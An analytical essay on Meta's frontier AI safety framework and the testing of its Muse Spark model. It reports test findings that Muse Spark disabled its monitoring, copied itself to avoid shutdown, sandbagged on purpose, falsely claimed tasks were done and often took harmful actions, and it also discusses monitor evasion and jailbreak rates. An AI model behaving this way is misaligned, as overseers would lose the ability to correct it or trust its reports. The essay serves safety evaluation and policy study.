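The Center for AI Policy objected that a model had to have *all* the abilities a scenario required, so one that helped with a single important step would be missed. This is partly right. The high rating did cover help with key tasks, but Meta first tested for the full set of abilities, and only a model that had them all was certain to be tested on whether it could enable an attack.

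Meta said little about safeguards beyond giving four examples: further training, filters against misuse, blocking users by country or because of sanctions, and releasing a model in stages. Stein-Perlman did not find them promising. They offer little protection once the weights are public. He took the policy to mean that Meta would not publish the weights of a dangerous model, and would make any such model it offered through its own service fairly resistant to misuse. He also thought Meta could easily avoid ever having to stop development. A critical rating depended on the "proposed deployment context", so Meta could propose a narrower release, or point to safeguards so heavy that they made the model much less useful.

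Meta's framework did not include loss of control among the dangers it covered. METR listed the dangers covered by each of the twelve policies, and eight included loss of control, autonomous behavior or AI that does AI research. The four that did not were from Meta, Cohere, NVIDIA and the Emirati company G42. The Center for AI Policy found the omission strange at a time when experts expected AI agents to be a major trend of the year. Meta's staff did write that a deceptive model might spoil a test and that automated AI research might make a model more capable, but they treated both as complications in measuring other dangers.

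SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, assessed Meta's framework more favorably. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and ranked Meta fourth.

| Part of the policy | Anthropic | OpenAI | G42 | Meta | Google DeepMind | Median of twelve |
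|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% | 17% | 23% | 22% | 16% |
| Analyzing risks | 21% | 28% | 18% | 27% | 21% | 17% |
| Treating risks | 41% | 38% | 24% | 20% | 27% | 21% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 38% | 15% | 12% | 20% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 24% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

Meta scored highest, at 41%, for describing how a model could lead to a disaster, which was the strength of starting from outcomes. Its governance score was below the median. Stelling and colleagues gave credit for written commitments and did not judge whether the company had set its thresholds at the right level or kept its promises. AI Lab Watch, which looked at a broader range of safety work, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Meta's policy was therefore better than most as a document, but that is limited evidence about its practice.

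The Center for AI Policy's last complaint was that no US law required Meta to follow its own policy, but California's SB 53 now does. Stelling and colleagues report that the law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, though nobody yet knows what a court would count as a violation. A $1 million fine is small for Meta, and the law also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, since firm commitments are easier to violate.

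Meta also issued a version 1.1 with the same date as the original. The company's later change log doesn't list it. Its six outcomes, "uniquely enable" standard and four examples of safeguards match what critics quoted in February 2025, so any changes were probably minor.

### What Meta changed in April 2026

Version 2 came out fourteen months after version 1, together with the first Muse Spark. In Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the company described it as "significantly updated and more rigorous" and said that it applied to open models, closed models and models offered through an interface for developers. The announcement did not mention that Meta had softened the consequences of a bad rating. The change log at the back of the framework did:

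| Rating | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |
| High | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate (now "moderate or lower") | Release | Deploy |

Meta may release a model rated high or critical risk only after showing that mitigations (safeguards) have reduced the risk to moderate or lower.

According to the log, Meta also replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute" as the main standard for the two upper ratings. A model substantially contributes to an outcome if it is "a material factor", which is much easier to satisfy than being essential. Meta now rates a model high if its release *could* substantially contribute to a scenario. As before, a model is critical if its release could uniquely enable a scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk enough. A model is now also critical if continuing to develop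 it could itself substantially contribute to a disaster, for instance because someone might steal the weights or because the model might act on its own inside the company.

The high rating changed slightly less than described in the log. Under version 1, any model that provided significant help already received that rating, and the step from "significant" help to "a material factor" is fairly small. Meta raised its standards more for the critical rating, where it can now act on a danger that arises before release.

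Meta also rewrote the scenarios in ways that answer some of the earlier objections. A cyberattack now counts even if the victim has only the security typical for its kind of organization. Meta now compares a model's capabilities with what attackers could do without frontier AI, rather than with the price of hacking services on the black market. When deciding how dangerous a model is, Meta considers whether it can automate even one step that currently holds attackers back. The scenarios became narrower in one respect, because a break-in now has to cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss.

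Meta has only partly closed the loophole about existing AI models. It now excludes general-purpose AI from the baseline when it decides which outcomes belong in the framework. But its definition of an uplift study still gives the control group "existing AI models". A study designed that way could find that a model adds little, even if that model and competing models have together made an attack far easier.

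Version 2 has some of the numbers that version 1 lacked. Tests for cyberattacks start with simple hacking challenges, and a model gets ten attempts at each. If it succeeds on fewer than 75% in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower and need not go further. This is a cautious place to start. If each attempt has an independent chance *q* of success, the chance of at least one success in ten is

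1 − (1 − *q*)¹⁰

which reaches 75% when *q* is only about 13%. A model that reaches 75% in any category gets a provisional high rating, and Meta will not release it in the planned form until it has faced harder tests, such as breaking into a realistic corporate network without setting off an alarm. Meta also set limits on how often safeguards may fail, which it first applied to Muse Spark.

The log also records a new loss-of-control domain, a new definition of frontier AI, and several measures to improve accountability. Meta named the officers who make the decisions, promised a preparedness report for each frontier release, and said it would publish a description of how its models should behave. It also promised to review the framework at least once a year and to justify any changes in the log. But the log gives no reasons for the changes in version 2, including the removal of "Stop". Stelling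 and colleagues had warned a few months earlier that without a log and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible update from a weakened commitment.

### One model under both versions

Suppose Meta is training a model that can help small groups of moderately skilled people make a known biological weapon. Of every 100 groups that try, 2 would succeed without the model and 6 with it. (The figures are invented.)

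Under version 1 the model is not critical, because some groups succeed without it. But it triples their chances, which is surely significant help, so Meta rates it high. The instruction for that rating is "Do not release", though researchers can go on developing the model.

Under version 2, the model is rated at least high because it is a material factor in the four extra successes. The rating rises to critical if Meta also finds that an attacker could steal the weights during development. The same model may now get a worse rating than before, though that rating comes with a milder instruction, "Develop with mitigations".

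The loosening is easier to see if none of the 100 groups could succeed without the model. The model then uniquely enables the attack, and if Meta cannot find adequate safeguards for its planned release, the model is critical under both versions. The 2025 version would have required Meta to stop development, while the 2026 version requires it to put safeguards in place and does not explicitly require it to stop.

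The two versions might lead to similar decisions in practice. Version 1 also let Meta resume work once it had adequate safeguards. Meta concedes in version 2 that the security a critical model needs is "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because developers need wide access to the model. Work would probably slow almost to a halt until the risk was reduced.

But the default has changed. Version 1 required Meta to stop development and then justify restarting, whereas version 2 sets two different conditions for continuing. The table of ratings allows development if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", which Meta does not define. The text after the table requires safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Under version 1, someone at Meta who wanted to halt a project could point to the words "stop development". Now they would have to argue that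 the safeguards are inadequate, and the Chief AI Officer would probably judge that argument. Some other labs have also weakened their pledges to pause.

There is a case for the new wording, because a company that finds a danger usually has options besides carrying on or stopping. Staff who expect a high rating to end their project also have a motive to avoid giving one, and they may give it more readily if it leads to better safeguards instead. This works only if Meta is honest about whether the safeguards are effective.

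Version 2 may be the stricter of the two in practice for open weights. Meta says it will test safeguards against attackers who can retrain the model when it plans to publish the weights. Ordinary safety training would fail that test. Meta could still offer the imaginary weapons model through its own app, with filters and monitoring, but it could not publish the weights unless it found a safeguard that survives retraining.

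### Which dangers count

Both versions cover a danger only if it meets four criteria:

- **Plausible:** Meta can trace a path to the disaster and simulate at least one scenario along it.
- **Catastrophic:** the harm would be large, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause the disaster at that scale, at that cost or with that level of skill using existing tools. Version 2 specifies that these exclude general-purpose AI.
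- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** the harm would be felt at once, or nobody could prevent it after a certain point.

These criteria keep the list short enough to test, but they exclude most harms that build up slowly or that people can partly repair. Meta acknowledges that such harms can be serious and says it handles them through other safety processes, but it does not say which of those processes would stop a release.

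The framework leaves out mass manipulation, a notable omission for a company that runs social networks. According to METR, OpenAI and NVIDIA both included persuasion in their policies in early 2025. Stelling and colleagues noted that Meta published criteria without explaining why the risks it left out do not meet them. Meta might argue that propaganda fails the last two criteria because it is old and shifts opinion gradually, but it has not made that argument in the framework.

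Meta explains in Version 2 that it left out nuclear and radiological weapons because the hard part of making a nuclear weapon is getting the material, and an AI model can supply only knowledge. It lists these weapons as an emerging risk for further study, along with AI that controls machinery, such as a swarm of drones.

The plausibility criterion matters most for a company with skeptical leaders, because it puts the burden of proof on whoever is worried. A danger that nobody knows how to simulate stays off the list, however severe it would be. The criterion still requires less evidence than Zuckerberg's 2026 essay, where he said he would change strategy if harmful examples began to emerge, since a simulation can come before any real harm. Under a partial exception in version 2, a model can also be critical if it introduces new catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity Meta "cannot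 adequately characterize or bound with current methods". That could cover a danger nobody foresaw, provided someone at Meta notices it. Stelling and colleagues had found almost no company with a process for noticing such dangers. Meta's process consists mainly of periodic workshops with experts, which it had already described in version 1.

### The loss-of-control domain

Meta added loss of control to the framework in version 2. It thought many of the possible disasters were impossible to foresee, so instead of using its earlier method for weapons and hacking, it looked for the controls that would have to fail before a disaster could happen, and chose two.

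One is the ability to evaluate a model before release. Meta could lose this ability if AI speeds up AI research so much that new capabilities appear faster than staff can test for them, or if models behave differently in tests than in real use. For example, a model that can recognize when it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, might behave well only during the test.

The other is the ability to monitor a model in operation. Meta could lose this ability if the model disables the monitoring systems or learns to behave in ways they do not detect.

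Neither loss is a catastrophe in itself. A lab that can no longer test its models may go for months without anything bad happening. Meta connects these losses to catastrophe by assuming, in a footnote, that "catastrophic harm would eventually materialize" once an AI system stopped performing as intended. It adds that it would be unrealistic to expect a system in that situation always to behave as intended. LeCun would probably reject this, because he expects engineers to notice misbehavior and correct it as they go, while the footnote is based on the worry that they might not be able to.

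Meta tests models in two stages. It first runs fairly simple checks, such as whether a model can consistently complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more. If the model passes any of them, Meta gives it harder tasks, including research that a senior engineer at Meta might do to improve AI. Meta also tests whether a model can evade monitoring. It treats a model as capable of the most worrying kinds of evasion unless it can rule this out with reasonable confidence. This rule matters because a model good at hiding its abilities would leave little evidence of them.

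Meta tries to define what would count as an acceleration in AI progress. In each of several fields, such as mathematics and science, at least two of the latest benchmarks would have to be saturated within 18 months, each within six months of its publication. A benchmark is saturated when models score so well that the test can no longer be used to tell them apart. The definition is clear enough for outsiders to check, but confirming an acceleration this way could take a year or more, and by then Meta might already have fallen behind with its testing.

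If a model does well on the harder tasks, Meta makes a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough, to help decide between a high and a critical rating.

Meta's definition of loss of control includes being unable to contain an AI system or shut it down, but neither of the two outcomes in the new domain covers containment or shutdown. A model that resisted shutdown in full view of its monitors would therefore not reach the high rating for that alone. Meta lists three related dangers only as emerging risks, without thresholds: a model copying itself to outside computers, a model gathering money and computing power for its own ends, and a gradual loss of human oversight as staff come to depend on AI and forget how to check its work. Meta says it does not yet know how to test for these. It plans to include "acquiescence to shutdown" in its description of how models should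 behave, and to report how well they comply.

Meta's safeguards against loss of control are mostly plans for research, such as better detection systems and ways to keep models easy to monitor. This is typical of the industry, whose measures Stelling and colleagues had described as "vastly underdeveloped" a few months earlier.

Meta's safety rules left out loss of control under LeCun and added it after Wang took over, which is consistent with skeptical leaders having kept it out. But Meta was also later than its peers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that most companies' frameworks covered advanced autonomous behavior, and that several developers added sections on misalignment, manipulation or self-replication in 2025. A company revising its policy in early 2026 would therefore have had good reason to add the subject whoever was in charge.

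### Which models count

The framework applies only to what Meta calls frontier AI, so a model outside that definition needs no rating. Version 1 defined the term inconsistently. Meta said in the introduction that the framework covered models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, but in the definitions at the end it mentioned only models that exceed them. Under the narrower wording, a company slightly behind its rivals would have had no frontier models, even if all the leading models were dangerous.

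In version 2, a model qualifies if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that it is likely to be more capable in one of the three risk domains than Meta's existing models or the most advanced models anywhere, or at least as advanced as a model that Meta has already found dangerous without safeguards. Because the comparison can be with Meta's own models, almost every major new release should qualify.

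The other is that Meta used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it. If 100,000 chips each did 400 trillion useful operations a second, they would get there in

10²⁶ ÷ (10⁵ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds

or about 29 days. The total includes later training as well as the initial training on text, so Meta cannot stay under the limit by doing more of the work at the end.

Computing power is a crude measure of danger, and developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less of it. But with this measure, nobody has to judge how capable a model is before testing it. Together the two tests are much better than the old definition. Small changes to a model that Meta has already rated do not require a new report. The changed version keeps the old rating and needs at least equivalent safeguards. This saves work, but it relies on Meta to recognize when a series of small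 changes adds up to a large one.

### Security and what is "commercially practicable"

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without Meta's filters and monitoring. To prevent such theft, Meta promises stricter access controls for a critical model, but only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". The same words appeared in version 1, and IoT World Today's *Meta Plans to Limit Release of Risky AI Systems* quoted them.

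The first half of the condition is reasonable, because nobody can promise security that does not exist. The second half allows Meta to decide that protecting a model would cost too much or slow the business down. Every company has to limit its spending on security, but a critical model is one that could help cause a catastrophe before Meta has released it, and most of the people harmed would be outsiders who had no say in that spending.

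Meta also attaches the condition to the wrong rating. In both versions, it promises to protect high-risk models from theft without mentioning cost, and adds the condition only for critical ones. This may be because foreign government spies are much harder to keep out than ordinary criminals. If so, Meta could have said which attackers it does and does not expect to stop.

Version 2 also weakens the limits on who can access a critical model. Under version 1, Meta would strictly limit access to a small number of experts, and the exception for cost seemed to apply only to the protections against hacking. Version 2 replaces the limit to a small number of experts with "heightened access controls", overseen by the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk, and the exception now directly follows these controls. If adequate security is too expensive, the obvious alternative is to stop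 developing the model, but Meta removed that instruction from the same row of the table.

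## How Muse Spark was tested and approved

Muse Spark, the model used in Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, was the first to go through the 2026 process. Meta published version 2 of its framework on April 7, 2026 and launched the model on April 8, along with an announcement that included benchmark scores and a post about the new framework. It published the full evidence on April 28 in the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, which is more than 150 pages long.

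Meta had promised such a report "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", and twenty days may qualify. It had also promised to document what it learned from trials with small groups of users before a launch. It ran these trials with early versions of Muse Spark, after preliminary tests and with biological and chemical safeguards switched on. But in April it confirmed only that the trials had taken place, and said it would report incidents and findings from such trials for future models.

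### From "high risk" to release

Meta tested Muse Spark in several forms. The model on its own had safety training but no filters. A "helpful-only" version lacked most of that training, so testers could see what the model could do for someone who got past its refusals. The finished product, Meta AI, included standing instructions, tools and filters.

Biology and chemistry caused the most concern. On a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, Muse Spark scored 49.7%, well above the experts' baseline and level with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Vaccine researchers need the same skills, so a high score does not show that a model would help an attacker. Meta therefore worked with the AI company Faculty on 44 tasks whose difficulty normally stops people from carrying out an attack. Specialists wrote a marking scheme for each task. Meta counted a model's answers as "possibly enabling" if they earned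 at least half the available points on average.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Possibly enabling, Muse Spark | Possibly enabling, best open-weight model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | 15 | 10 | 8 |
| Biological weapons | 16 | 8 | 9 |
| Planning, secrecy and other practical work | 13 | 12 | 12 |

These scores are rough. The models had no internet access or other tools, so a real user might get more help. But an answer can earn most of the points and still contain a mistake that would ruin the attack. Meta's specialists had listed such mistakes, but they disagreed so much about them that Meta left the mistakes out of the scores. The open-weight model, which Meta did not name, also graded every answer, including its own, and may have scored its own answers too high.

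Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark would contribute substantially to an attack, so it rated the model high risk before safeguards, even though people could already download a model that performed about as well. Under the 2025 framework, Meta could have argued that Muse Spark therefore added little. The rating is good evidence that the 2026 revision made a practical difference, though Meta also had less reason to avoid a high rating because it no longer meant "do not release".

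The risk left after Meta applied its safeguards, called residual risk, had to be "moderate or lower". Meta trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, added filters, and set up systems to deter repeated attempts and detect suspicious patterns over time. It published almost nothing about the deterrents and monitoring because it thought details would help attackers, so most of the public evidence is about refusals.

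The main test was BioTIER, a set of 501 prompts from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. The prompts cover regulated pathogens and toxins, research that could make a pathogen more dangerous, and knowledge that could help someone start a pandemic. Meta AI refused 98.0% of them, or all but about ten. When Meta disguised the prompts with five well-known tricks, such as putting the request in a poem, the refusal rate stayed between 92.6% and 99.2%.

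Meta had set much looser limits in the framework: at least 80% refusals or safe answers on the plain prompts and at least 40% under each attack. Suppose a model sat exactly at the 40% limit and every attempt had an independent chance of success. Someone who tried five times would get an answer with probability

1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 99%

At Meta AI's worst measured rate, 92.6%, at least one of five tries would succeed about 32% of the time. That figure assumes the tries are independent, which real ones are not, because a model that refuses a question once will probably refuse it again. Still, a model at the limit would depend heavily on Meta noticing people who keep trying, and outsiders cannot check how well Meta does that.

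The tricks were also fixed templates that did not adapt when they failed. For general crimes, Meta ran a tougher test with 202 harmful requests. It tried increasingly strong attacks on each one, ending with an AI attacker that held conversations of up to five turns and learned from its failures. By the end, at least one attack had worked for 52% of the requests to Meta AI, compared with 31.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 81.7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

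Muse Spark did better on its own, at 44.6%. Meta traced most of the difference to the product's standing instructions, which made the model more willing to help. Meta had already lowered Meta AI's figure from 63% by rewriting those instructions before launch.

Meta reported no attacks of this kind on the biology prompts and said only that it planned to investigate them. The 52% figure can't be applied directly to biology, because the safeguards there may be stronger than the general ones. But Meta says in its framework that it will consider attackers who use state-of-the-art methods, and its evidence on biology does not cover the method that worked best elsewhere. Attackers would have had to work through a monitored chat window, which makes automated attacks harder.

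Testers from the company HandshakeAI also attacked the product by hand for about 149 hours, concentrating on sexual and violent crimes, other crimes, and self-harm. Nine of their 58 attempts on Meta AI succeeded. After Meta made fixes, the testers retried 34 lines of attack that had worked on earlier versions, and two still worked.

Wang and the Director of Alignment and Risk made the final ratings after regularly consulting legal, policy, risk and compliance staff. They judged the residual risk "moderate or lower", without estimating how much more likely an attack had become. On the published evidence, that was a reasonable decision for a chatbot. Meta AI refused 86.7% of the virology questions that specialists thought a model should refuse, compared with 47.6% for Claude. The drawback is that some of the people it refuses will be honest virologists.

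### What Meta left out

Meta did not test malicious fine-tuning, in which an attacker retrains a model to remove its refusals or improve its dangerous skills. It assumed that users would have no access to the weights, which was true because the release was closed. People had undone Llama's safety training by retraining it, so keeping the weights private let Meta skip the hardest test in its framework. The assumption would fail if someone stole the weights, and Meta described its security only in general terms, listing measures such as an inventory of weights, limits on access and monitoring for theft.

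The omission also means that the April evidence cannot justify the open release of Muse Spark 1.2 in October.

Meta also did not fully assess the risk from new biological weapons. It concentrated on known weapons because people could use the model only through Meta's own products. It thought Muse Spark "may show similar risks" for new weapons and put off the full assessment until a later release made it necessary. Meta's reason is only partly convincing, because a well-funded group of scientists can use those products too. But designing a new pathogen relies more on specialized software, which the chatbot could not run. When Meta gave the model such software in a test, the model averaged 46.2 out of 100, behind GPT-5.4 at 58.5 and Gemini at 59.5.

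More surprisingly for a social media company, Meta published no figures on everyday content safety. It tested Meta AI against its content rules in many languages and reported only that the product met internal standards. By contrast, loss of control takes up more than 20 pages, more than either biology or hacking. One would expect a lab run by AI risk skeptics to prioritize everyday content safety over loss of control.

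### The hacking tests and Irregular's assessment

Muse Spark solved 86.4% of Meta's own collection of 198 simple hacking challenges within ten attempts. A success rate of 75% in any category triggers harder tests, and at least one category must have reached it.

In one of these, called CyberGym, a model has to find and trigger security flaws in real open-source software. Muse Spark succeeded 43.5% of the time on its first attempt, while Anthropic had reported 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. Poor tools can cause a low score, so Meta ran Claude with the same tools Muse Spark had used and got 72.2%. This makes it more credible that Muse Spark scored lower because it was weaker at the task.

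Irregular, a company that tests AI models on hacking, used its own private challenges and software. Muse Spark solved 19 of 27 short tasks at least once in 20 attempts. It solved none of ten longer scenarios, which required breaking into a network and moving from machine to machine. It often scouted the network competently and sometimes got in, but then failed to get further. With no success in 200 runs, its average success rate on those scenarios is probably below about 1.5%.

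Irregular agreed with Meta in *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that the model could not carry out the attacks described in the framework. Irregular announced in the same article that it had started working with Meta, so it had a business reason to stay on good terms. However, a result of zero out of ten is hard to interpret generously, and Meta found no significant difference when it ran the challenges itself.

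The moderate rating depends partly on how much automating a single step of an attack should count. Muse Spark solved 12 of the 16 short tasks on installing malicious software or evading detection. Meta's harder tests include automating one step that holds attackers back, but its example of a result that earns a high rating is a complete attack on a company's network. Irregular thought the model might help a skilled operator with narrow tasks. Moderate is a fair rating on this evidence, but a stricter reader of the framework could have asked which of the solved tasks involve steps that hold real attackers back.

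### The limits on dishonesty and harmful actions

Besides its limits for biology, the framework sets limits for two tests of how a model tends to behave. MASK first finds out what a model believes, then pressures it to say something else. The score is the share of cases in which the model stays honest. Agentic Misalignment gives the model a job as an agent, in situations where a harmful act would help it reach its goal or avoid being replaced. The score is how often the model commits the act.

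| Test | Meta's limit | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioTIER, refusals | at least 80% | 98.0% | 75.4% | 95.4% | 59.2% |
| MASK, honesty | at least 40% | 89.1% | 90.3% | 83.4% | 44.1% |
| Agentic Misalignment, harmful actions | at most 50% | 47.7% | 0% | 0% | 51.4% |

The BioTIER comparison somewhat favors Meta. BioTIER tested Meta's model as a finished product but tested the others through developer interfaces, which may lack filters that the companies use in their own apps.

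Muse Spark passed the third test by 2.3 points. Meta published the 50% limit one day before the launch, when it must already have had most of its results. A limit is a real commitment only if a company sets it before knowing the score, and Meta has not shown when it set this one. Nothing published shows that Meta chose the number to suit the model, and Muse Spark's scores are far from the other two limits. But readers cannot tell whether it did, so the pass is very weak evidence that the model was safe. The limit can be a fairer test of models that Meta finished later.

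The level of the limit is a bigger problem than its timing. A model could take the harmful action in half of the scenarios and still pass, even though two of the three rivals never took it. The MASK limit is similarly loose, since all four models met it, including one that was honest less than half the time.

It is also unclear whether these two limits applied to Muse Spark. Meta applies them once a model reaches certain levels of ability, and gives two examples. In one, the model can complete most software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more. In the other, it can carry out a malicious task alongside the user's task without doing the user's task any worse.

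Muse Spark fell short of both. It completed 42.9% of a set of software tasks that take people over an hour. When Meta gave it a secret side task, its success on the main task dropped from 81.7% to 49.2%, often because it finished the secret task and stopped. On this reading, a score of 60% on Agentic Misalignment would not have broken the rules either.

But those were only examples, and the framework also mentions the worrying ability to do badly on dangerous-capability tests on purpose while doing normally on others. When told to do this, Muse Spark scored about 32 percentage points lower on biology and chemistry questions and less than half a point lower on general knowledge. That appears to meet the condition for closer examination. Meta then checked whether the model could hide what it was doing, and found that a simple monitor reading its reasoning caught more than 90% of cases, with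 false alarms below 5%.

For the same reason, Meta rated loss of control "moderate or lower". It argued that the model lacked the skill to speed up AI research beyond Meta's ability to test it, or to escape monitoring. For example, Muse Spark won a medal in 15.8% of the machine learning competitions it was tested on, far below the 60% Meta regards as a warning sign. With a monitor watching its actions and answers, it completed both its main task and a secret one only 8.8% of the time.

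Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, gave Muse Spark scenarios that showed its developers would shut it down because its goal conflicted with theirs. Muse Spark tried to disable its monitoring "at significant rates", and when strongly urged to pursue its goal, it often copied itself to another server and replaced its successor. Without strong urging, it acted deceptively in 8% of cases on average, and in 30% of cases involving impossible coding tasks, where it falsely claimed to have finished.

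Meta published these results but gave them little weight because the scenarios were simple and artificial. That is a fair reason not to treat them as predictions. However, the framework has no threshold for self-copying, so even a more realistic test would not automatically have changed the rating. Meta's conclusion rests mostly on what the model could not yet do, and that reassurance will not last as models improve.

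### Weaker results against attackers

Meta reported poor results for Muse Spark as an agent. The AgentHarm benchmark tests whether an agent will carry out malicious multi-step tasks, such as fraud or harassment. Muse Spark completed 26.0% of the harmful work, compared with 21.6% for Gemini, 10.2% for GPT-5.4 and 8.2% for Claude. On AgentDojo, the benchmark Meta had used to test LlamaFirewall, attackers hijacked Muse Spark on 11.7% of first attempts, compared with 3.0% for Gemini, 2.0% for GPT-5.4 and 0.2% for Claude.

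Meta said it ran these tests with future products in mind. Meta AI had only a few connections to outside services and could not take high-risk actions, so most of the attacks would not have worked on it. Meta said it would strengthen the model and add defenses before giving it more power to act. That order was sensible, and by publishing the scores in advance, Meta gave readers something to hold it to.

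Muse Spark did better on requests for help with hacking. Meta applied 22 standard jailbreaks to 600 such requests, and at least one jailbreak worked on 9.0% of the requests. For the three rivals, the figure was between 31.7% and 59.0%, though again some of the difference may be due to filters missing from the developer interfaces.

One outside test came from Scale AI. Meta described Scale as an independent evaluator, but few auditors would agree, given its ties to Wang and Meta. Still, the results do not look biased in Meta's favor. On a measure of harmful compliance, where lower is better, Muse Spark scored 20.3 and Meta AI scored 24.0. Both did worse than versions of Claude Opus 4.6 (13.0) and GPT-5.4 (14.8) but better than Gemini (29.8).

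### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes good behavior in a test less reassuring. Muse Spark writes out its reasoning before it answers, and that reasoning often included remarks such as "This is a test for stereotyping." Apollo Research found a higher rate of evaluation awareness in Muse Spark than it had seen in any other model.

Meta searched the model's reasoning for such remarks in its own behavioral tests. It found some suspicion in 19.8% of samples from public tests but only 2.0% from internal ones. (The detailed results give 17.6% and 1.0%.) The model may have read about the public tests during training, or the internal ones may have been more realistic. A new private test would solve the first problem but would not help if it was as contrived as the public ones.

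Meta then compared the model's behavior with and without signs of suspicion. It reported a difference in 3 of 20 evaluations, and in all three the model did better when it showed suspicion. The 20 probably include ten biology and chemistry tests where suspicion was rare.

| Test | What it measures | Suspicious | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AbstentionBench | Declining questions that have no answer | 82% | 57% |
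| CharXiv Missing Images | Inventing the contents of a missing image (lower is better) | 14% | 32% |
| IHEval | Obeying the right instruction when two conflict | 87% | 82% |

The model's suspicion that it was being tested had little effect on the published scores. On AbstentionBench, it voiced suspicion in 8.5% of samples, so even if suspicion caused the whole 25-point gap, it would have raised the overall score by only about 2 points. The suspicion may not have caused the gap, since an obvious trick question is easier to recognize as a test and easier to answer correctly. Meta acknowledged this, and acknowledged that a model might act on a suspicion without writing it down.

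A more serious weakness is that the nine tests for which Meta listed results do not include MASK or Agentic Misalignment, the two tests of behavior that have limits. If Muse Spark behaved better on Agentic Misalignment because it suspected it was being tested, its true rate of harmful actions could be above 47.7%, which is already close to the limit. Apollo had the same difficulty with its own results, because the model often explained its honest behavior by saying that it had recognized a test.

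When asked to identify samples from Meta's safety tests, Muse Spark recognized 43% of them as tests, about the same as GPT-5.4 and far below Gemini's 90%. Apollo's finding may therefore partly reflect how readily Muse Spark writes that it might be in a test. If so, it is easier to check than a model that recognizes just as many tests but doesn't write that it has.

A model being tested for dangerous abilities may do badly on purpose to look safe. Meta told Muse Spark that earlier versions had been shut down for showing too much expertise in biology. Its accuracy on biology and chemistry questions fell by about 4 points, and the share of answers in which it reasoned about hiding its abilities rose to 15.2%, from 2.2% under the mildest pressure. Without such prompting, it voiced suspicion in at most 2.1% of samples on any of these tests.

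This casts little doubt on the biology decision, since Meta had already rated the model high risk, and hidden ability would have mattered only if it were enough for a critical rating. It casts more doubt on the moderate rating for hacking, which hidden ability could have changed, because Meta ran its experiments on deliberate failure only in biology and chemistry. Still, the hacking results look like a real lack of skill. On CyberGym, Muse Spark tended to keep guessing at inputs instead of using the debugging tools it had, and it failed in much the same way in Irregular's tests as in Meta's.

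### Muse Spark Contemplating and version 1.1

On June 3, Meta released a mode in which several copies of the model work on a problem together. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) kept all the April ratings. Refusals on BioTIER fell to 95.4% and honesty on MASK to 82.5%, both well within the limits. The scorecard has no result for Agentic Misalignment, a test that Muse Spark had narrowly passed.

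Meta did not repeat the practical hacking tests either. It relied instead on the argument that the new mode ran only in a chat window, where it could not use hacking tools, and that it would be no better at hacking than the original for the same amount of computing. Meta again left out malicious fine-tuning and postponed the full assessment of new biological weapons.

Version 1.1, released on July 9, was a larger step because outside developers could now build agents on it. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) shows large changes in three months:

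| Test | Muse Spark 1.0 | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, hacking challenges solved on first attempt | 65.4% | 92.9% |
| CyberGym, flaws found in real software | 43.5% | 59.0% |
| Irregular's long hacking scenarios | 0% | 0.5% |
| MASK, honesty | 89.1% | 95.7% |
| Agentic Misalignment, harmful actions | 47.7% | 1.1% |
| AgentDojo, successful hijackings | 11.9% | 0.7% |
| General harmful requests, successful attacks | 25.2% | 0.5% |

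Some of the older figures differ from those Meta gave in April. For the same model, the rate of successful attacks on general harmful requests was 44.6% then and is 25.2% here, so Meta must have changed how it measured this rate. The improvement is still very large by the new measure.

Meta could no longer rule out a high rating for hacking before safeguards, even though version 1.1 almost never completed one of Irregular's scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 managed 26% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 17%. Meta was therefore more willing to assume danger than in April, which made sense because developers could connect the model to tools. After adding safeguards for the developer interface, Meta again judged the residual risk "moderate or lower".

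The fall in harmful actions from 47.7% to 1.1% shows that Meta could improve on the April figure and that the 50% limit was very lenient. It is less clear how far the improvement extends beyond the test, because Agentic Misalignment is public and developers can train for it, knowingly or not. Meta says it reduces this risk by keeping some of its tests from the staff who train models, but it does not name those tests.

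Meta kept the loss-of-control rating at "moderate or lower" in July, though some of the relevant abilities had grown. The score on a test of whether a model can discover and get around restrictions in its computing environment rose from 29.3% to 55.1%. A Meta agent hacked another company in August.

Meta also tested how well version 1.1 resisted attacks on agents when it had no outside defenses. This was the right test, because developers might ignore Meta's advice to add their own defenses, including strict lists of permitted tools. As in the Llama years, customers had to install part of the protection themselves.

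Meta went further in fitting access to the evidence when it held back one setting of version 1.3 and kept Muse Wonder's weights private.

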